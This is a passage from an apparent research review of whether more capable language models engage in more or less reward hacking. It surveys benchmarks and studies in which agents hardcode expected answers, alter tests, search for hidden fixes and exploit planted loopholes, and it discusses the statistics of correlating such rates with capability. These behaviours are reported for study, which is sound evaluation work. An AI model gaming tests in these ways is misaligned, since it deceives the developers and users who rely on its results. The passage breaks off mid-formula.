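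Thaman interprets the increase as a difficulty threshold, below which good training prevents hacking and above which the training stops working. But two levels of difficulty are not enough to distinguish a threshold from a steady increase. Roth and colleagues used five levels, allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. In most combinations of model and game, the hack rate rose at each step, which looks more like a gradual effect.

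This matters for the claim about capability because making a model stronger should reduce how often it gets stuck, much as making its task easier would. On one fixed benchmark, models with higher MMLU scores could therefore take fewer shortcuts only because they get stuck less often. The same models might show no such trend, or the opposite one, on tasks that challenge the best of them.

One way around the problem is to use tasks that no agent can solve honestly, as ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does. According to Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, the benchmark takes existing programming problems and changes their tests so that the tests are wrong or contradict each other. An agent that passes must have cheated, so a more capable agent cannot lower its cheating rate by solving the problems honestly. On the version built from contest problems, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the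 time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%.

EvilGenie has nine problems of a related kind, in which the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. GPT-5 hardcoded expected answers on four of them (44%) and Claude Sonnet 4 on three (33%). On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 did so once and Claude three times. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the difference for GPT-5 is large enough to need some explanation. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld suggest that models are more likely to hardcode an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is plainly wrong.

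An impossible task therefore removes one way that capability affects the results, but it still doesn't measure only the propensity to cheat. It can also miss agents that cheat and still fail. Some of the cheating in ImpossibleBench consisted of correcting a wrong test. This broke an explicit instruction, but many programmers would have welcomed it.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine recent models 20 repair and development tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui removed all traces of the finished fixes from the project history, blocked the network, and counted the models' attempts to find a finished fix anyway. Nearly all of the models searched the project's history, its internal storage or the rest of the machine. Claude Opus 4.8, which served as a baseline, met the criteria for an attempt on one task, where looking at installed packages was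 a reasonable part of the job.

The attempts were concentrated on tasks whose results varied widely across repeated runs. Gui treats this variation as a sign of difficulty, but a task that every model always fails would have no variation. It is more exact to say that models look for the answer on tasks near the limit of their ability. Some of the actions counted as attempts, such as listing the libraries installed on the machine, are ones an honest engineer might also take.

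Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answer, "not a sign of intelligence". That may well be right, but this study cannot settle it because it does not measure capability separately, rank the models, or compare models before and after such training.

### Before and after reasoning training

Comparing models within one family avoids some of the confounders that arise when comparing models from different developers. The most common such comparison is between a model before and after reinforcement learning that trains it to reason at length, usually on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check.

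Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four such pairs of open models in eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quarterly quota and can reach it only by recording invalid sales. In another, one of several tasks has an empty instruction file, and the checker will accept an invented answer. The researchers chose shortcuts that take little skill so weaker models could also use them.

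One setting uses MMLU questions. The prompt states that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and the model counts as gaming the specification if it chooses that answer. A weak model could also choose it by mistake, so shortcuts are hard to distinguish from inability here, though less so than in SpecBench.

In all four pairs, the model gamed specifications more often after the reinforcement learning, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. (A 32% relative increase would raise a rate of 20% to 26.4%.) The increase was smallest for OLMo 3, an open research model whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of two reasoning models. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the other settings, which fits the idea that models carry over habits from training tasks that resemble the test.

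Some of the increase probably comes from ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that before the training, models had more trouble with the complicated settings and sometimes did not get far enough to cheat. The trained models also mentioned opportunities more often in their reasoning, but the earlier ones may have noticed the same opportunities without saying so. The pairs therefore show that this kind of training raises the rate of cheating, but not how much of the rise comes from inclination and how much from skill.

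The difference is much larger between the two DeepSeek models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four types of job. Their success rates were close, at 77.8% and 81.2%, so ability at the tasks is unlikely to explain the gap.

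Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training, not only in reinforcement learning. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the setting and the exact model. For V3 and R1, a later relative of R1-Zero, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the rate rose by 56%, compared with a factor of 23 in Thaman's comparison. The rate rose in both studies, but neither number would be safe to apply to another model.

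Training can change how much a model hacks without visibly changing its capability. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments that used reinforcement learning to train language models in four small environments with loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In some cases, their scores on the standard task measures stayed the same or improved. On a plot of shortcuts against a capability score, such a model would move straight up, or up and to the right.

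Letting a trained model reason for longer can vary its ability without changing its training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this meant about 2,500 or 16,000 tokens of reasoning. All six models gamed specifications more on average at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced the rate. The two Claude models were also at or near their highest rates with no reasoning. A weak average effect is not surprising, because longer reasoning gives a model more time both to find a loophole and to decide against using it.

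### Larger models under the same training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, varied model size instead. They trained models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family on the same programming problems, with the same budget and reward. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether the programs worked.

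A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. This is stricter than SpecBench's gap, because an honest attempt that works in most cases but fails in some would usually score above 10% on the complete tests.

| Model size | Hack rate after training | Understands the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
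| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

For the last column, Beigi and colleagues asked each model three questions about fixed examples of hacked programs: whether the program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. The column shows the share of examples for which the model clearly addressed all three. The smallest model rarely did so and also rarely hacked. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces at least occasionally, so it cannot reinforce an exploit that the model never finds.

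Qwen, OLMo and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all had hack rates of 45% to 50%, so size mattered much more here than family. This is the clearest recent support for the view of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, because larger models hacked more under the same flawed reward. However, the study covers only three sizes, all small by current standards, and every model was trained in an environment that rewarded cheating. It shows how readily larger models learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded, but not how often finished products cheat.

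Better understanding of loopholes also does not always mean more hacking. Llama 3 8B Instruct understood the loopholes in 82% of examples, more than the largest Qwen model in the table, but its hack rate was 48%, compared with 65% for the Qwen model.

Beigi and colleagues further separated understanding the loopholes from exploiting them by changing the reward partway through training. When the 14-billion-parameter model was hacking 40% of the time, they began rewarding it for passing the complete tests. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 training steps and later reached 3%, but the model's understanding of the loopholes barely changed. After they restored the flawed reward, the hack rate rose to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

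### Why the direction changes

Ability has two opposing effects on shortcuts. It makes the honest route easier, so a model gets stuck less often, and it makes exploits easier to find. Training changes how willing the model is to use an exploit it has found. A simple formula puts these together for a model that tries the honest route first:

exploit rate = (1 − s) × f × u

Here s is the chance that the model solves the task honestly, f is the chance that it finds an exploit if it doesn't, and u is the chance that it uses an exploit it has found. Suppose f is 5% for a weak model, 50% for a middling one and 90% for a strong one, and u is 40% for all three.

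| Task | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Solves 10%, exploits 1.8% | Solves 50%, exploits 10% | Solves 90%, exploits 3.6% |
| Hard | Solves 0%, exploits 2% | Solves 10%, exploits 18% | Solves 50%, exploits 18% |
| Very hard | Solves 0%, exploits 2% | Solves 0%, exploits 20% | Solves 10%, exploits 32.4% |

Although the three models are equally willing to cheat, a researcher who compared only the middling and strong models would conclude that capability reduces hacking on the moderate task, has no relation to it on the hard task, and increases it on the very hard task. If she added the weak model, the hacking rate on the moderate task would first rise with capability and then fall.

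Suppose the strong model's developer trains it not to use exploits, which lowers u from 40% to 5%. The model's hacking rate on the very hard task falls from 32.4% to about 4%, well below the middling model's 20%. The comparison would again suggest that capability reduces hacking, although the training caused the drop.

The numbers are invented, and real models do not always try the honest route first. The agent that finds the answer in a nearby file may take it because that is quicker. But the evidence supports each part of the formula. Hacking rose in the experiments with harder tasks, which lowered s without changing the exploits. It fell when Beigi and colleagues changed the reward, which lowered u without changing the model's grasp of the loopholes.

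For f, Roth and colleagues hid the answer to a Wordle game in six places, each harder to get at than the last, ending with an encrypted file in a crowded set of folders. Hacking fell as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, always used the file when the prompt gave its location and never when they would have had to search for it. A study that only used hidden files would have recorded no hacking by either model. Thaman also found that basic precautions, such as keeping answer files out of reach and protecting the checking scripts, reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in how often the models succeeded.

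The studies disagree mostly because the models they compared differed in different ways. EvilGenie gives every model the same problems, so stronger models have less reason to cheat, and training probably also changed between the Claude models. Beigi and colleagues compared small models in an environment that rewarded exploits, so their results depended mostly on whether a model could find one. The 13 models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark succeed at broadly similar rates, between 76% and 89%, so the largest difference between them is training.

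SpecBench's results are harder to interpret because its programs are long, and a model can fail at one part and take a shortcut in another. Even if its plot measured shortcuts perfectly, a downward slope would describe only those tasks and those developers' training methods. Applying it to more demanding work would mean assuming that the models' honest success rates and their training carry over.

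| Study | What varies | Capability measure | Shortcut measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt | Ability of reinforcement-learning agents | Several kinds of ability | High reward with a poor true result | More shortcuts with ability |
| Thaman | 13 models | Success on the same tasks | Exploits found in logs | No consistent direction |
| Thaman | DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero | Success on the same tasks, nearly equal | Exploits found in logs | Far more after reinforcement learning |
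| Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld | 10 models | Problems solved | Judge's reading of the code | Fewer with ability, most clearly among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| Roth and colleagues | 12 models | Games won without hacking | Use of planted loopholes | No clear direction |
| Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini | Models on impossible tasks | Not part of the cheating rate | Passing tests that no honest program can pass | Not established from the two rates given here |
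| Gui | Nine models | None | Attempts to find the finished fix | Not measured |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Four pairs before and after reasoning training | None; training stage only | Gaming in eight settings | More after training, by 32% to 170% |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning effort in six models | None; effort only | Gaming in eight settings | Slightly more with effort |
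| *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* | Training in flawed environments | Standard task scores | Use of four kinds of loophole | More after training, sometimes with equal or better scores |
| Beigi and colleagues | Three model sizes, same training | Number of parameters | Passing flawed tests while failing complete ones | More with size |

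## Computing the relation across a small set of models

A researcher who has a capability score and a shortcut rate for each of ten or twenty models can compute the correlation with one line of code, but interpreting it takes more care. With so few models, dropping two can change the coefficient substantially, and even a stable coefficient usually has several possible explanations.

### Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

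In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed such correlations for many safety benchmarks. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. For example, a bigger model might do better on a "safety" test just because the test rewards knowledge.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, and used the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score meant safer, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the safety and capability scores. MMLU alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the capability score, so it would have been a decent substitute. The high correlation is unsurprising because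 the models ranged from 0.5 to 180 billion parameters.

To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests meant to measure similar things. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. If a safety benchmark correlates with capability that strongly, they take it as a sign that the benchmark largely measures capability. They call correlations below 0.4 low.

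| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises what most people consider right or wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safety training | -0.31 |
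| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | -0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | -0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but the contrast between ETHICS and the two tests of behaviour is still useful. More capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing, but they were also more sycophantic and behaved worse in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure capability and tests of propensity may not, though they advise checking each benchmark instead of relying on that distinction.

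Their results on calibration show how capability can be built into a measure of something else. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared differences between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, and it has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The refinement part of the Brier score shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so an accurate model can get a good score despite poor calibration. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the calibration error alone. SpecBench's gap resembles the Brier score because it combines cheating with the ability to write working programs, while an exploit rate is closer to the calibration error.

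An important objection to the method is that capability might really make models safer, in which case a good safety benchmark would also correlate highly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but argue that such problems will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on others. That may be sound advice about research priorities, but it doesn't establish what the benchmark measures. Zhao and colleagues would interpret a strong negative correlation between MMLU and SpecBench's gap as capability reducing reward hacking. By the reasoning in *Safetywashing*, the same correlation would suggest that the gap largely measures capability. The coefficient can't distinguish between these interpretations, so the choice has to rest on how the gap is constructed.

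A third possibility is that more capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have done more safety work on them. A reader, shash42, raised this in a comment on adamk, Ren and colleagues' (2024) summary of the work, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models are sampled, and suggested that the method works best within one class or family of models.

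Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned how the paper combines correlation with the slope of the fitted line. A correlation of -0.9 could describe hacking rates that fall from 50% to 5% or from 5% to 4.5%, and only the first drop would matter much to a user.

### One benchmark with two answers

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the correlation can depend on how researchers score a single benchmark. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They also gave the models the same 500 MMLU questions and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, so the capability scores were comparable.

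One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, contains 571 records of what an agent did, 301 of them unsafe and 270 harmless, and the model has to label each one. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels correctly, specificity is the share of harmless records that it labels correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A model that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 100%, a specificity of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

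Across 20 models, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge and 0.16 with specificity, although both measures came from the same answers. A researcher would therefore conclude that R-Judge is closely tied to capability if they used balanced accuracy, but hardly tied to it if they used specificity.

The likely reason is that specificity depends heavily on how readily a model calls records unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B had a specificity of 4% and a balanced accuracy of 52%, so it caught practically every unsafe record by calling nearly everything unsafe. OpenAI's o3-mini had a specificity of 97% and a balanced accuracy of 76%, so it caught only about 55% of the unsafe records. Balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and recall, cancels much of this difference and leaves how well a model tells safe records from unsafe ones, which more capable models should do better.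 Recall alone had a correlation of 0.40 with MMLU, so balanced accuracy was more closely related to MMLU than either of its parts.

A correlation between MMLU and one safety benchmark may not hold for another one meant to measure the same property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the model rankings produced by benchmarks with the same label, from a set of 56. The rankings agreed consistently for capability labels but not for safety labels.

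R-Judge's specificity at first looked like a capability measure. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but fell to 0.16 once they had 20 models.

### The interval for eight models

A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how far a correlation from a small sample could be from the true one. SpecBench seems to cover about eight models. Suppose their MMLU scores and shortcut rates had a correlation r of -0.6. The usual method first converts r to a scale on which its errors are roughly bell-shaped:

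z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Here z is -0.69. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, or 0.45 for eight models. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from -1.57 to +0.18, which converts back to correlations from -0.92 to +0.18. The data would therefore be compatible with an almost perfect negative relation or a weak positive one. A common adjustment for rank correlations widens the interval slightly, to between -0.93 and +0.25.

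| Number of models | 95% interval for a correlation of -0.6 |
|---|---|
| 8 | -0.92 to +0.18 |
| 13 | -0.87 to -0.07 |
| 20 | -0.82 to -0.21 |
| 40 | -0.77 to -0.35 |

By the same approximation, a study of eight models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.85 or stronger. Wang and colleagues give a corresponding figure of 0.62 for their 18 models. With only ten models, *EvalSafetyGap* could not determine whether the relation between capability and resistance to attacks was positive or negative, because its interval was too wide.

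Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the models are a random sample, while researchers generally test the models they can get access to. The interval for a correlation of 0.85 across nine models runs from 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes the 0.16 that Wang and colleagues found later. Their first nine models were not a random sample of the eventual 20.

Small samples also produce strong correlations by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off, a correlation of -0.64, between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what two unrelated measures would produce.

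### Thirteen models from four developers

The success and exploit rates that Thaman published for the Reward Hacking Benchmark are enough to work through a real case. The coefficients below come from applying Spearman's formula to those rates and are not Thaman's own. OpenAI's five models, ranked here from lowest to highest, are the simplest group to start with.

| Model | Rank by success | Rank by exploit rate | Difference (d) |
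|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 3 | -1 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 4 | -1 |
| o1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| o3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When no two models are tied, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. Among OpenAI's models, the more successful ones tended to use exploits more often. When models tie, the researcher gives each the average of the ranks they share, then computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. This method gives the coefficients for the other groups.

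| Models | Number | Correlation of success with exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.06 |
| All except Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI only | 5 | 0.70 |
| Anthropic only | 4 | -0.74 |

The first row alone suggests that success and exploits are unrelated. Without the two newest Claude models, which rank near the top for success and never used an exploit on the standard tasks, the same data suggest that more capable models cheat more. Anthropic's models alone suggest the opposite. Using the exploit rates from the hard versions of the tasks changes the result for all 13 models only slightly, to 0.05.

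None of these coefficients is precise. The interval for all 13 models runs from about -0.51 to +0.59. For OpenAI's five models, 14 of the 120 possible orders give a coefficient of 0.70 or higher, so chance alone would produce a coefficient at least that high about 12% of the time. A coefficient based on four models is even less precise. The change from 0.06 to 0.59 is more informative than any single value because it shows that the apparent relation across the whole sample depends on two models from one developer.

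Replacing task success with MMLU scores would make the calculation more like SpecBench's plot. To get comparable scores for all 13 models, the researcher would have to run MMLU herself, preferably on every question. With the 500 questions that Wang and colleagues used, the typical standard error was 1.6 points, enough to swap the ranks of models with close scores.

### Why models from one developer are not independent

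The formula for the interval treats every model as an independent observation. But models from one developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes the same initial training. If Anthropic found a way to discourage exploits and used it on both Claude 4.5 models, their two exploit rates of zero are closer to one observation than two.

One remedy is to resample developers instead of models. Thaman's data cover four developers, so a researcher would draw four at random, allowing repeats, and include all the models from each developer drawn. She would compute the correlation, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Some draws would leave out Anthropic and others would include it twice, so the range would reflect how much the result depends on that company. The range would still be rough because there are only four developers.

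Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models resist jailbreak prompts, after allowing for MMLU and GPQA scores. If the models were independent, the interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.89. Resampling the eight developers gave a wider interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. The relation still appears positive, but it could be quite weak.

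The same principle applies whenever a study has more rows of data than models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studied whether pairs of models fail on the same questions. Its 38 models form 703 pairs, but every model appears in 37 of them, so the study resampled models instead of pairs.

A researcher can also compute the correlation separately for each developer's models. Wang and colleagues expanded their sample to 41 models from 12 developers, then did this for the six developers with at least four models. They used the jailbreak test and fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak information. A positive correlation means models with higher MMLU and GPQA scores behaved more safely.

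| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | -0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | -0.60 | -0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | -0.40 | -0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | -1.00 | -0.40 |
| Weighted average | | -0.14 | +0.26 |

Most of the individual values mean little. With four models, an exactly reversed order like Mistral's occurs by chance once in 24 times. But the table does not support a general rule that a developer's more capable models are its safer ones. The correlation for blackmail and leaks was -0.44 across the original 21 models and -0.16 in the larger sample, where the interval ran from -0.54 to +0.22.

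The differences between developers were easier to see. Among models with roughly equal MMLU and GPQA scores, o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. These gaps may come from training, or from abilities that the two exams don't measure.

### Measurement error and a narrow range

Random errors in either score make a correlation look weaker than it is. The size of the effect depends on each measure's reliability, which is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between models:

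observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each test in half and checking how well the halves agreed. Reliability was 0.96 for their MMLU questions and 0.70 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios. If the true correlation between the two tests were -0.6, the expected measured correlation would be -0.6 × √(0.96 × 0.70), or -0.49. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations.

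A test's reliability also depends on how much the models' scores vary. In the larger sample, MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Among the recent models with published MMLU scores, the middle 80% span 6.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 if the scores are bell-shaped. Reliability is 1 minus the error variance divided by the total variance. If differences in test settings and memorised questions add errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability would be 1 − 2²/8.7², or 0.95, in the larger sample, but only 1 − 2²/2.4², or 0.31, among the recent models.

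A narrow range weakens the correlation even if both measures are perfect. Height predicts success at basketball quite well among all adults, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If u is the standard deviation in the narrow group divided by that in the wide one, the correlation in the narrow group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. For MMLU, u is 2.4/8.7, or 0.28. A correlation of -0.6 across the wide sample would shrink to -0.20 among the recent models. With the measurement error from the first example, it would be about -0.17, and a researcher would need roughly 270 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. The actual number would be higher because MMLU is less reliable among the recent models.

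*PropensityBench* (2025) measures models' propensity for dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers, and concludes that general capability is largely independent of safe behaviour. That may be right, but a moderate correlation could also appear as 0.10 if the models were similar in capability or the scores were noisy.

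Neither formula justifies assuming that a strong relation lies behind every weak correlation. Both also cover only unrelated errors. A fault that affects both measures can create a correlation instead of hiding one. For example, AgentHarm counts a model's response as safe if the model attempts a harmful task and fails. Of the 18 models tested on all three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score, so some of its apparent safety may have been inability.

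### What partial correlation can remove

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities go together once a third has been allowed for. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on all three, predicted the first two from the third, and correlated what the predictions left over. A formula that uses the three ordinary correlations gives nearly the same result:

partial correlation of x and y, given z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

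In Thaman's data, let x be the success rate, y the exploit rate, and z an indicator equal to 1 for the five models whose later training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning for reasoning and 0 for the others. Across all 13 models, r_xy is 0.061, r_xz is 0.296 and r_yz is 0.847. The partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is therefore -0.37. Among models with the same kind of training, the more successful ones tended to have lower exploit rates, although the unadjusted correlation was close to zero.

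The partial correlation is weak evidence that capability reduces shortcuts. Its interval runs from about -0.78 to +0.25, and the estimate is +0.21 without the two Claude 4.5 models. It also depends on Thaman's debatable division of the models by training.

Partial correlation can only adjust for what the researcher has measured. Release dates are public, but the number of months a company spent removing shortcuts usually isn't. Adjusting for a rough measure of a confounder also removes only part of its influence. Suppose that developers' resources fully explain a correlation of 0.64 between two measures, each of which has a correlation of 0.8 with resources. Adjusting for the true level of resources would reduce the 0.64 to zero. If the researcher has only an estimate with a reliability of 0.7, the partial correlation is still 0.35, and she might mistake it for a direct relation. Wang and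 colleagues note a similar limit in their own work. MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or the use of tools, so their adjusted results may still reflect differences in those abilities.

Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If capability reduces shortcuts because it lets models solve more tasks honestly, a researcher who adjusts for honest success removes the effect she is looking for. In SpecBench, the obvious adjustment for programming ability would be the hidden pass rate. But the gap falls by almost as much as that rate rises, so adjusting for it would leave only small differences in the visible scores to correlate with MMLU.

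## Choosing a better capability measure and a better comparison

Researchers planning a new study of reward hacking need to record what they can't work out afterwards, such as whether a model that didn't cheat was able to. They also need a capability measure that separates the models they want to compare, and a set of models and tasks in which capability is the main difference.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

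The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from several dozen benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

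This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an older model scored 50% on an old exam and a newer model scored 50% on a new one. A third model scored 88% on the old exam and 27% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is two units above the old exam's difficulty and one unit below the new exam's, so the new exam is three units harder. The newer model is therefore three units more capable than the older one, although their scores are the same.

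Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. The size of the unit is arbitrary too. To fix both, they set the difficulty of the Winogrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

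The index can separate models that score close to the maximum on MMLU, because harder benchmarks still distinguish them. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are two points apart on MMLU. Their capability scores on the index's original scale are 1.60 and 1.81, and that difference is a fifth of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which scores 2.65.

It also predicts performance on long tasks fairly well. Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon and got an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect prediction). GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

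But no index can show large differences between models that are similarly capable. In late 2025, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Studies that compare open and closed models, such as SpecBench, could therefore overstate the open models' capability.

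### Skill at the same kind of work

A study of shortcuts in programming could measure capability by programming ability. How often a model gets stuck on a compiler depends on how well it programs, and a general index measures that only partly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for software engineering, which requires scores on at least two benchmarks in that field.

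The researcher should measure capability and shortcut-taking on separate runs. If she used SpecBench's hidden pass rate as the capability score and its gap as the shortcut score, a run that happened to go well would raise the first and lower the second. She could instead divide the tasks in two, close every known loophole in one half to measure capability, and use the other half to measure shortcut-taking.

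SWE-bench Verified is a tempting alternative because many models have a score on it. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and must write a repair that passes tests it can't see.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description didn't include. For one of these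 problems, the original repair fixed three faults, but the model's instructions covered only one.

OpenAI selected problems that models often failed to solve, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it still represents about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one, it recalled the software version that introduced a setting the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore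 reflect better memory rather than better programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks is that the tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. This fault matters particularly for a study of shortcuts, because it would make a model that writes code only to satisfy tests look more capable.

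### When cheating changes the capability score

METR's time horizon is closer to the long jobs in SpecBench than an exam is, and it uses almost the same formula as the ECI. The task's length takes the place of its difficulty:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

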